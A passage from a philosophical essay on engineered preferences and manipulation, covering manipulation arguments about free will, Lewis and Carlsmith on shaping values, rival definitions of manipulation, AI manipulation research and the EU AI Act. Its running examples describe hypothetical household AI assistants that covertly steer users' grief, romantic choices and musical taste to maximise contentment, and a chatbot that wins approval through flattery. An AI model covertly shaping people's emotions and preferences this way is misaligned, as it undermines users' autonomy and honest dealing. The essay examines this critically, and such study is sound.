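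Someone who doubts that engineering matters can accept this second premise and work through the cases in reverse. People already respect preferences that come from an ordinary upbringing. If none of the steps between upbringing and the button makes a difference, they should also respect a preference that comes from the button. This reversed argument has a stronger starting point than Pereboom's, because many people doubt that anyone deserves blame if determinism is true, but hardly anyone thinks determinism would make it acceptable to ignore what people want.

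### Two ways to answer him

Critics of Pereboom can reject either premise. Those who give a soft-line reply accept that the button excuses Plum but see a relevant difference somewhere between the button and ordinary life. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation changes the process leading to the killing so much that Plum no longer exercises his own agency. If so, the button is not comparable to an upbringing.

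The philosopher Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, warns that such objections may succeed only temporarily, because the argument's defender can usually repair the example. In an earlier version of Pereboom's example, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every mental state from moment to moment. Critics objected that this left no agent to blame, so Pereboom revised it to have the neuroscientists press a button just once.

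McKenna prefers a hard-line reply, which accepts that the cases are alike and denies that the button clearly excuses Plum. He starts from the ordinary case, where someone with an open mind would not yet know whether Plum is responsible. If the cases are alike, she should be equally undecided about the button case. McKenna claims only that Pereboom has not shown that Plum is not responsible, which is enough to block the argument.

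To make this easier to accept, McKenna points to drastic changes that nobody engineers, such as a religious conversion or the birth of a child. He also describes a woman whose parent died slowly during the early, brutal years of chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and she regards this history as a source of her freedom. Most people would hold her responsible for what she does as a result, although she had no more control over her childhood than Plum has in the training case. Pereboom accepts that such examples count somewhat against his argument, which he describes as "not rationally coercive", meaning that someone can react differently to the cases without being irrational.

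### From blame to respect

Only part of this dispute bears on whether a preference deserves respect, because that question is about how other people should treat what someone wants, while the question of Plum's responsibility is about what he deserves for what he did.

If preferences didn't deserve respect when causes beyond a person's control produced them, then under determinism no one's preferences would deserve respect.

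Plum's preferences can matter even if he is not responsible for acting on them. A three-year-old and a man with advanced dementia aren't responsible for much, but it matters what they want for supper. If the neuroscientists had given Plum a love of gardening, he might deserve no credit for his roses, but it would still be wrong to dig them up.

The hard-line reply doesn't excuse the neuroscientists either. Even if Plum is fully to blame for the killing, they turned him into a murderer, and he has a serious complaint against them. The philosopher John Martin Fischer suggests that our unease about people like Plum is really about their autonomy, which he believes responsibility doesn't require (reported in De Marco and Cyr 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*). A person is autonomous, roughly, if she governs her life by values that are her own. If Fischer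 is right, our unease is good evidence that something has gone wrong with Plum's control over his own life, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether he is to blame.

The sceptic's argument therefore supports treating an installed preference as the person's own once she has it, but it doesn't justify installing one. A man whose parents locked him in his room until he had practised the violin may now love playing it. His neighbours should respect that love, even if they think his parents were wrong to lock him in.

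### Endorsement and history

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's history affects her autonomy. Harry Frankfurt holds that only her present state of mind counts. A desire is her own if she approves of being moved by it, which is close to reflective endorsement. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) discusses Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who would take his drug whatever he thought about it but is glad to want it. An unwilling addict has the same craving but wishes he didn't, so he can regard it as a force acting on him. Frankfurt applies his view even to manipulation. De Marco and Cyr quote him as saying that the degree of a person's autonomy does not "depend on the origin of the conditions which lead him to choose".

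The philosopher Robert Kane, whom McKenna quotes, objects by pointing to B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*. The community's founder boasts that everyone there can do whatever they like. The community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have, and they are entirely satisfied with those wants. On Frankfurt's account they could hardly be freer, but Kane thinks they lack a deeper freedom because other people created their purposes.

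Alfred Mele's best-known example, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), compares two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but values many other things more than philosophy, and she has thought carefully about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Brainwashers then give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

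Frankfurt's view implies that the two women are equally autonomous, but Mele disagrees. He holds that a person does not possess a value autonomously if it bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, it is "unsheddable" (she is practically unable to get rid of it or weaken it much), and she did not arrange the bypassing herself. The last condition exempts people like Hansel, who chose his own conditioning.

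In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman tests a preference by asking whether the person would have resisted the change if she had paid attention to it as it happened, with her judgement unimpaired. Beth would have resisted, since she had already refused the dean. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks instead whether she would feel alienated from the value if she reflected on how she came to have it. Beth might pass this test, because someone with Ann's values could be appalled by the dean's methods and still be grateful for the book she has nearly finished. But this test relies on judgement that the brainwashers have already changed, and any approval given after an intervention has the same weakness.

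Talbert defends a position close to Frankfurt's, using a more violent example by Mele in which brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously hurts someone, that person has good reason to resent her, even without knowing where her ill will came from, because her action expresses real ill will. This is persuasive about blame, but it takes the point of view of the person Beth hurts. In the milder example, Beth the philosopher has hurt nobody, and she is the one with a complaint against the dean.

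Theories that count history explain that complaint better, but they don't settle what Beth's friends should do next. Even if her new values are not her own, her old ones no longer exist, and restoring them against her will would mean brainwashing her again. Her friends should probably tell her what happened and, if she still wants to spend Sunday in the office, let her. The dean's treatment of her can be a grave wrong even though her friends now have reason to respect the values it produced.

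### Sour grapes

Some changes in preference are suspect even though nobody engineered them. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose a violinist fails an audition for a touring orchestra and soon feels that she never much liked the idea of touring. She has unconsciously made the disappointment easier to bear by devaluing what she can't have.

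Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires. The violinist might admit that she wanted the job, accept that she won't get it, and set out to enjoy teaching more. She could end up a contented teacher either way, but with character planning she chose the change and knows what she has given up. Elster adds that sour grapes tend to make people think less of what they can't have, whereas character planning tends to make them value their available options more.

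A simple way to tell them apart is to offer her the orchestra job again. If her dislike of touring disappears immediately, it probably depended on not having the choice. If she has come to love her pupils, she may turn the job down.

Elster's distinction is independent of the one between natural and engineered preferences. Nobody designed the violinist's dislike of touring, yet it is a poor guide to what she wants. She may have partly cultivated her love of teaching, and that preference may still be a good guide. An AI that aims at contentment could even produce sour grapes on purpose, by leading people to devalue what they can't have.

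### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis also thought that shaping feelings could be entirely proper. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) begins with a school textbook that claimed a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis replied that the waterfall deserves the feeling. He thought feelings can fit their objects, as grief fits a death, or fail to fit them. Children have to learn which feelings fit, so in his view a teacher who trains a child to admire what is admirable helps her see it properly.

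This training becomes conditioning when the trainer recognises no such standard. Lewis gives the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be true, and Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he teaches it only because the belief is useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who rears birds for purposes they know nothing about.

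Lewis called the standard the Tao, Chinese for "the Way", and thought that the world's moral traditions broadly agreed on it. He feared a future generation of "conditioners" who could choose their descendants' values but no longer believed in the Tao. Even a sense of duty couldn't guide them, because they would be deciding whether anyone should have one. Man's conquest of nature would then mean the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

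By Lewis's test, Dov's assistant was conditioning him. It made no judgment about whether free jazz deserves to be loved, and would have trained him to love advertising jingles if that had been more likely to make him content.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Lewis in *On the Abolition of Man* (2024), an essay prompted by the question of how far people may shape the values of AI systems and future generations. He notes that Lewis says almost nothing about what to do if the Tao does not exist. He argues that if influence without the Tao is tyranny, ordinary parents are tyrants too, only less powerful. A mother who wonders whether to teach her small son to share can't find out what he really values, because he doesn't have settled values yet. Adults are also partly unformed, and they shape one another whenever they argue, make music or fall in love.

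Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing a person with choosing who will exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who wants only paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Choosing Bob goes against nobody's wishes, and Bob is as free as anyone else to act on what he cares about. But if Alice already exists, breaking into her house while she sleeps and changing her brain to make her more like Bob goes against her wishes. By this distinction, what the dean did to Beth is like the break-in.

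People who don't believe in an objective morality can still object to how a preference was engineered. Carlsmith suggests asking whether the person consented, understood what she was agreeing to, and could have declined, and how she was influenced. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Even an objective morality wouldn't justify brainwashing people into accepting it, just as Christianity doesn't require an inquisition.

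Carlsmith allows exceptions. If the only way to stop a Nazi from shooting five children were a dart that permanently made him kind, he thinks it would be permissible to fire it. The dart is justified because it prevents murder, and that justification would not apply to firing one at a harmless neighbour who spends her days stacking paperclips in her yard.

Carlsmith gives the better account of acceptable ways to change someone. Lewis's test depends too much on the trainer's sincerity, since the cult that made Elsa love jazz may have sincerely believed that jazz was divine. But Lewis noticed a difference that rules about method can miss, between a teacher who wants her pupils to hear something in the music and one who only wants them to be easy to please. Even someone who doubts that any music objectively deserves love can recognize this difference.

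### A designer and a purpose

We can test whether it matters that Beth's new values were engineered by keeping those values fixed and varying how she acquires them. In every version, she ends up working twelve hours a day, enjoys it and approves of her life. Three features matter in their own right: whether the change bypasses her judgement, whether she can reverse it, and whether one party controls the values of many people. The presence of a designer and the designer's aim matter less than they seem to, and the speed of the change hardly matters.

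*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, another 2024 paper by De Marco and Cyr, describes a case with no designer. Natalie, a gentle woman, wakes up with a killer's values after a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house. De Marco and Cyr expect that people who would excuse her if psychologists had changed her values would also excuse her when a storm did. If a storm had given Beth her new values, she would have lost just as much of her old life, and the new values would be no more her own.

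Other cases seem to show that a designer does matter. In one by Mele, the goddess Diana creates a human embryo, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Many people think Ernie is less responsible for doing it than Bernie, who is exactly like him but had no designer. But whatever this implies about blame, Ernie had no earlier values for Diana to override, and his wishes matter as much as Bernie's.

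Some philosophers also cite experiments by Murray and Lombrozo (2017) as evidence that people are more ready to excuse someone when a manipulator is involved. In one story used in the experiments, somebody drugs a businessman to make him desperately want to kill. In another, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and he kills the person in front of him because he would rather kill than be scalded. De Marco and Cyr object that the drug also changes the man far more than the nut does, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manipulator.

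A designer, unlike a storm, could have asked Beth before changing her preferences. She can therefore complain that the dean didn't, and the change is a wrong against her as well as a misfortune. But that doesn't make her new love of philosophy any less hers.

The designer's aim matters even less to Beth's position. Suppose the dean's team meant to brainwash a colleague but had the wrong address. Beth would have the same values and the same complaint, as she would if the dean had wanted to make her happy rather than improve the department's ranking, though we might then think better of him. De Marco and Cyr use a mistake like the wrong address to challenge theories that excuse people only for what their manipulators intended.

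The aim matters more if the designer stays involved. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose theory De Marco and Cyr discuss, observes that a manipulator can watch his victim and push her back whenever she strays from his plan, which bad luck can't do. If the dean dies the next morning, Beth may get bored with philosophy in a few years and take up sailing again. Whether she can do that if he keeps the brainwashers on contract depends on his aim. A household assistant is in the same position as the living dean, since it remains present after it has influenced someone.

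### Bypassing, speed and the way back

Now suppose the dean takes Beth to lunch and argues that the book she abandoned was the best thing she ever wrote. She thinks about it all summer, rereads her notes and gradually comes to prefer Ann's way of life. The dean set out to change her values and succeeded, so her new preference is an installed one. Yet hardly anyone would object, because he gave her an argument and let her judge it, while the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess her values and decide which to keep. A storm also bypasses that ability, even though nobody designed the change.

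But bypassing alone is not enough to condemn an influence. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has given up snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes hidden messages at him that give him a resistible urge to eat about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. It seems implausible that Carl is responsible when he gives in to ordinary urges but not when he gives in to these. People are often influenced in ways they don't notice, and most of these influences leave them able to decide what to do.

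Mele therefore excuses people only under much stricter conditions. The person must have been responsible for her earlier values, and those values must have ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. The bypassing must have changed her values radically, without her consent, and left none of her old values strong enough to help her act differently. Beth has lost all her reasons for protecting her weekends, while Carl still has his reasons for avoiding snacks. The more a change affects the values someone would use to judge it, the more it matters whether it bypassed her judgement.

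People rarely come to feelings and tastes, such as love for a person or a saxophone solo, through argument. For these, engaging someone's judgement can only mean that she is able to notice what is happening to her and turn away if she doesn't like it.

Mele's conditions also require the change to be sudden, but speed seems to matter only because it affects this chance to notice. In a version of the story from *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr 2019), Beth is a student with many interests whose professor has her brainwashed. She is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned, and her surprise is a warning that something odd has happened. If the brainwashers had worked on her a little each night for three years, she might never have been surprised. Slow change is safer only if the person can see it, and Dov saw none of his over eight months.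 Fast change can also be acceptable, as when someone reads one letter from an old friend and decides to give up a job she has long hated.

Whether Beth can go back is a separate question from how she got her new values. Suppose that in one version of the case she can't shed them, and in another they weaken if she stops enjoying the work. In both versions, the same brainwashers gave her the same values she has today. But in the second she is much better protected if the dean was wrong about what would suit her.

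An off switch would not protect Beth in the same way, because she now loves her work and sees no reason to press it, just as Arneson would have no wish to undo the pill. Having her old values return automatically after a month would help more. She could then remember both lives and choose between them, though she would be choosing with her old values.

Preferences that nobody engineered can also be impossible to give up, and this isn't always bad. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, and wouldn't want to be able to. Permanence makes it worse to install a preference without asking the person, because any mistake will last, but it doesn't show that the preference belongs to somebody else.

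### One designer, many people

Suppose finally that a ministry gives Ann's values to every philosopher in the country. Beth's situation is the same as before, but nobody left in her profession would rather go camping. When the dean changed only her, her friends could notice that she had stopped coming out on Saturdays and ask what was wrong. Now everyone she works with thinks a twelve-hour day is normal, and if the ministry has made a mistake, few people in the profession are likely to see it.

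Concentrated control over what people want can be objectionable even when no one has been brainwashed. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. None had earlier values for him to erase, and all are glad to exist. He is still a tyrant, because he has used his own preferences to determine what everyone after him will want.

Culture also shapes millions of people, but usually through many sources that influence them in different directions. Parents disagree with teachers, advertisers compete, and teenagers dislike their parents' music. A state church or a single broadcaster can come closer to the ministry's power without any AI. The important questions are how few people or systems do the shaping, and whether the people they shape have access to other influences.

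The influence on each person can also be very small. If an assistant with a hundred million users raised each one's chance of preferring a quiet evening at home by two percentage points, no single user would have much to complain about, and most would never notice. But about two million more people would stay in, and the bars and choirs they used to go to would lose customers and singers.

If Ines's assistant ran every household in her city, its definition of a suitable partner would influence who fell in love with whom. Even if every couple were as happy as Ines and Piet and had agreed to the arrangement, whoever wrote that definition would still control a large part of the city's future.

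## What makes an influence manipulative

Beth's dean had the same goal when he argued with her over lunch and when he sent in the brainwashers, but hardly anyone would call the lunch manipulation. Most of the ways people influence one another fall between these two, such as flattering, sulking, nagging, dressing up and picking a good moment to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes this everyday influence from the wholesale reprogramming that philosophers of free will discuss. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and with coercion, which leaves a person only one reasonable option. But not every other kind of influence is manipulation. Putting on a good shirt for a first date is neither an argument nor a threat, and few people object to it. A manipulator must do something more specific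 to another person's judgement, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### Pulling someone away from an ideal

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to three levers, each with an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she thinks she has reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move her levers away from these settings.

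Manipulation includes tricks that involve no lie. For example, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off. The danger is real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. Jack mentions it because Jill is more likely to give in when she is anxious.

The definition also explains how the same technique can be manipulation in one case and help in another, a difference that no list of forbidden techniques could capture. In a story Noggle repeats, B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. They gave him a desire he had no reason to have. A therapist may use the same kind of conditioning to give a patient a desire the patient already thinks he should have, which is what Hansel wanted.

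For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person. He models this on lying. A man who sincerely tells you that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't a liar. Likewise, an advertiser who believes his own slogans isn't a manipulator, and neither is a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified, though the racist may be something worse than a manipulator. Part of Noggle's reason is practical. A rule against manipulation is of little use unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and they can be sure only of what they themselves think ideal.

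Well-meaning manipulators are a problem for Noggle's definition. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a doctor whose patient is too depressed to make the choice that fits her considered judgement. The doctor gets her to make it by exploiting the framing effect, which leads people to respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Gorin thinks this is manipulation, though he doesn't think it is wrong. Noggle would have to call it counselling, because the doctor was trying to move the patient towards the ideal.

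In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is nearly right but too broad. In one of her fictional scenes, Dick Cheney gets George W. Bush to approve torture by flattering his image of himself as a tough cowboy. In another, Karl Rove gets the same result by telling Bush that tough-looking decisions will help him win re-election. A president shouldn't approve torture for either reason, so both advisers move him away from an ideal. But Barnhill regards only Cheney as a manipulator, because Rove appeals to Bush's self-interest. She therefore adds that the target must fall short of the ideal in a way that typically doesn't serve the target's own interests, or probably won't in the circumstances.

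This would explain why it seems manipulative to bake cookies before a house viewing but not to put them in a bakery window, since the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house.

The word "typically" lets Barnhill include manipulation that happens to do good. For example, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. The medicine is good for him, but letting a flirtation decide one's treatment usually isn't. Whether the definition counts the nurse as manipulative depends on how broadly one describes the patient's weakness, since giving in to charm is mostly harmless, but giving in to it on medical questions mostly isn't.

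### Influence that stays hidden

Noggle and Barnhill focus on where an influence pushes people, whereas *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) focuses on whether people can notice it. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to work out what was affecting her.

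This definition captures how people feel when they discover they were manipulated. They feel played because they had misunderstood their own motives, whereas someone who gives in to a threat resents it but knows all along why she gave in. The definition also suits systems that know a great deal about their users. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

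However, some manipulators act openly. Barnhill imagines a father, Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to go on holiday and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing and cancel the trip anyway. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects several such cases. In one, taken from Gorin, someone competing for a promotion openly drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, and keeps offering her drinks until she relapses. In another, Zaire, who works in online marketing and understands targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She had no plans to have children, and she sees through the advertisements, but she begins to have doubts.

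Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their influence and failed. They argue that once someone knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. This seems wrong in the case of Zaire, who knew all about the influence and still couldn't discount it.

Klenk also objects that this definition makes manipulation depend on how alert customers are. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. By this definition, the salesman has not manipulated him, so it might seem to be the customers' job to prevent manipulation. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. But that reply doesn't help with Mike, who wasn't trying to hide anything.

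### Influence that ignores reasons

Klenk himself proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without caring whether it reveals any reasons she may have for it. The baby advertisements fit this well, because the advertiser shows them to Zaire to sell prams and would show her unrelated pictures if those sold more.

Klenk at first called this carelessness. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, and many manipulators plan carefully. *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses the same idea to argue against definitions like Noggle's, which treat the violation of an ideal as the manipulator's aim when it is only a side effect. For example, Jack wants to spend the holidays with his family and manipulates Jill into agreeing. He doesn't particularly want her to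 reason badly, and would be just as pleased if she agreed for good reasons.

A manipulator may even supply the good reasons himself. Gorin describes a man who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he gives you sensible advice, argues soundly and criticises other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. You trusted him on good evidence, and what he told you was true, but if you later read about his plan in his diary, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you. In another of Gorin's examples, a politician wins an election by arguing well for policies that are popular and, we may suppose, right. She adopted them only to gain the power to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which most of her voters don't want.

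Gorin concludes that manipulators use whatever works, which often includes good reasons. This is a serious problem for Noggle and Barnhill, because you didn't fall short of any ideal when you trusted the liar. They could reply that the liar and the politician were both concealing something important, but that reply borrows from the hidden-influence view. Klenk doesn't need that reply, because the liar would have used card tricks to win your trust if they had worked better.

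A chatbot trained to win users' approval may give accurate, well-argued answers as long as those answers win approval, so someone who checked only the answers would find nothing wrong.

Klenk's definition is very broad. He accepts that parents manipulate small children when they use whatever method will get the children into their coats, and he suspects that this is often fine. Noggle has widened his own account to cover cases like a teenager who nags for a new phone. The teenager doesn't give his parents a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, but they may give in against their better judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle now counts giving in like this as a mistake too, and defines manipulation as influence that works by causing mistakes.

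*An Elusive Concept* (2025), the opening chapter of a book by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, suggests that no definition may fit every case. Cohen thinks that calling an influence manipulation compares it to operating a mechanism, and that this comparison fits some cases better than others. He may be right about the word, but anyone who designs an AI still has to decide which kinds of influence to avoid, and the definitions differ on which those are.

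### Whether tastes have ideals

Grief can fit or not fit what has happened, so a manipulator can move it away from an ideal. But people dispute the ideals even for emotions. Noggle admits that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He isn't sure that an objective standard exists, so he looks for a standard in someone's beliefs instead.

Noggle's definition is even harder to apply to tastes. If neither loving nor hating free jazz is wrong, Dov's taste has no ideal to fall short of. The definition would then imply that nobody could manipulate such a taste by any method, not even the cult that made Elsa love jazz. Hume's good judges might supply an ideal, but Hume thought that good judges can differ without either being at fault.

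What the AI did can also be faulted under Noggle's ideal for desires. Noggle points out that conditioning can make people want something without changing what they believe. In the early weeks, Dov may have felt drawn to music that he still considered noise, so his desire didn't match what he thought he had reason to want. Once he had learned to follow the music, he considered it well worth hearing, and the mismatch disappeared. On this reading, the AI was manipulating Dov in the first month but not in the eighth, though it was doing the same thing throughout. That would be an odd result, because it would mean that influence stops being manipulative merely because it has succeeded.

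Susser and colleagues and Klenk avoid this difficulty because they define manipulation by how an influence works. Their definitions also explain why parents who play records at dinner usually aren't manipulating their children. Most of them just like the records and aren't trying to change anyone's taste.

### Verdicts on Henrik, Ines and Dov

Under Noggle's definition, the verdict depends on what the household assistant considers ideal. Its only objective is lasting contentment. If it also believes that people ought to feel this way, it was moving Henrik, Ines and Dov towards its ideal, and Noggle would have to treat it like the advertiser who believes his own slogans. Barnhill's draft also relies on the manipulator's ideals, so it gives the same result. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, so the table also shows the verdicts based on a sensible outsider's ideals.

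| Definition | Henrik's grief | Ines's love | Dov's music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle or Barnhill, by the assistant's ideals | No | No | No |
| Noggle, by an outsider's ideals | Yes | Yes | Only if tastes have ideals |
| Barnhill, by an outsider's ideals | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |
| Susser and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An outsider who thinks grief fits Ruth's death will agree that the AI moved Henrik away from an ideal. Under Barnhill's extra condition, the verdict also depends on whether missing out on grief is typically bad for people. Cholbi's account suggests that it is, while a defender of quick recovery would deny it. Barnhill also excludes cases in which someone changes the situation so that the ideal response is the one he wants. In her example, a man who wants to go camping asks the children whether they would like to go, in front of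 his reluctant wife, which gives his wife a good reason to agree. Much of what the AI did to Henrik was like this, since it is sensible to answer the phone when a friend rings or to help a neighbour who needs a hand with a fence.

Susser and colleagues' definition is hard to apply to Henrik's case for a different reason. They define manipulation as hidden influence on decisions. The AI hid what it was doing, but Henrik never made a decision about grieving.

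Ines did decide to live with Piet, but the AI steered her towards that decision by arranging her moods. It also kept her from learning how she felt in his company on a bad evening, which was relevant to her choice. Choosing a partner on such evidence is typically bad for people, so even Barnhill's definition applies, although the choice has turned out well for Ines.

Definitions based on where an influence leads give little reason to object in Dov's case, because free jazz is as good a taste to end up with as any. Susser and colleagues and Klenk would still count him as manipulated, because the AI hid its method and chose it only for its effect. But calling the AI manipulative in Klenk's sense isn't yet a criticism, since the parents with the coats are manipulative in that sense too.

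### What a trained system can intend

Philosophers wrote these definitions with people in mind. A human manipulator wants something, but it isn't obvious that a trained system does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing accounts by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes. If a path leads from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change the user's state of mind. For Henrik's assistant, one such path would run from the radio through his mood to the assistant's score for contentment. But a system may not act on an incentive, because training may have been too short for it to learn how. A system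 with random settings could also do something manipulative by accident, without any incentive.

Intent is meant to separate accidents from patterns. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what it does. One approach they discuss is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. Suppose the songs an assistant plays on the way to the climbing hall stop lifting Ines's spirits. If it keeps playing them, the songs may just be a habit. If it switches to a comedy podcast, and then to a prettier route when that fails, this strongly suggests that it was trying to lift her mood all along.

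Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't assent. Zaire's case is neither, because she never assented to the baby advertisements and nobody forced her to do anything.

Judging harm requires a baseline. On one proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Her state at the start is a poor baseline because people change anyway, often for the better, so researchers try to estimate how she would have changed without the system. For a recommender, it is unclear whether "without the system" means a random selection of posts, a competitor's selection or no platform at all. Intentional influence also isn't always manipulative. A program that chooses maths exercises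 to help pupils learn would be useless if it couldn't change what they believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to argue that machines can manipulate people even if they can't really intend anything. One is to call a system manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. Klenk's definition may be the easiest to apply, because a system can be indifferent to reasons without intending to manipulate anyone. A system that chooses its methods only by their effect on contentment is indifferent to reasons, whatever else goes on inside it.

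AI researchers still often treat manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition covers Henrik's case because it includes emotions. But the study measures manipulation by how far people's beliefs shift, and that measure would miss his case because his beliefs about Ruth's death never changed.

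### Letting people's own wishes draw the line

Franklin and colleagues, whose 2022 paper called for a science of preference change, distinguish changing someone's preferences from manipulating them, and hold that some changes are permissible. They look at people's meta-preferences, including those about how their preferences may change, to tell which changes are permissible. They give learning and deliberate character planning as acceptable ways to change, and subliminal influence and induced addiction as unacceptable. Someone whose preference comes from subliminal influence can't correctly understand why she has it.

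Franklin and colleagues argue that even the seemingly more objective standard of what people would prefer if they were calm, well informed and under no pressure depends on meta-preferences. Some people feel that their truest preferences emerge at emotional moments, and they would reject a test that required them to calm down first.

As the heroin model showed, an AI can't avoid such questions by relying on behaviour alone. Suppose people give high ratings to a flattering lie. Anyone who calls the flattery manipulative is saying that those ratings shouldn't count, and is therefore setting aside some of the preferences that people's behaviour seems to reveal. A person's own meta-preferences are a better basis for doing so than a programmer's opinion of her.

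But meta-preferences don't always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, but add that the platform may have a financial interest in ignoring the answer, and that respecting some meta-preferences would be unethical. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically defeat a strong ordinary preference. An AI shouldn't steer a man who loves musicals toward opera merely because he feels faintly that he ought to prefer it. Some people also have no relevant meta-preference. Ines, for example, may never have considered whether a machine should schedule her moods.

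### What the law and the companies forbid

European law uses a different test for manipulation. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. The clause that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) quote from the 2021 draft in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* covered only subliminal techniques used to distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm. They also discuss a broader ban that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023. It added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it covered techniques with either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour.

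The Act the EU adopted in 2024 kept both additions. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Henrik's missing grief does not obviously meet any of these conditions, and Dov's new taste does no significant harm. Ines made a decision she would not otherwise have made, but living happily with Piet is not a significant harm. Even a companion app that used guilt to keep a lonely user talking would not be banned unless it caused significant harm.

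Franklin and colleagues argued in 2023 that the ban should cover preferences as well as behaviour. They feared that a system could distort someone's preferences now and affect her behaviour only much later, when the law might not apply. Their proposal might cover Dov's case, but it could also cover much else, because they count any mental process that makes someone like or dislike something as a preference.

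Companies' own rules can go further than the law. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules apply even if the influence doesn't lead to a harmful decision, so they would count against what the household assistant did in all three cases.

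The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for instance by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The rule plainly covers a chatbot that secretly promotes a political party. It is less clear whether it covers Henrik's assistant, whose designers gave it the agenda of making him content.

### What respect requires

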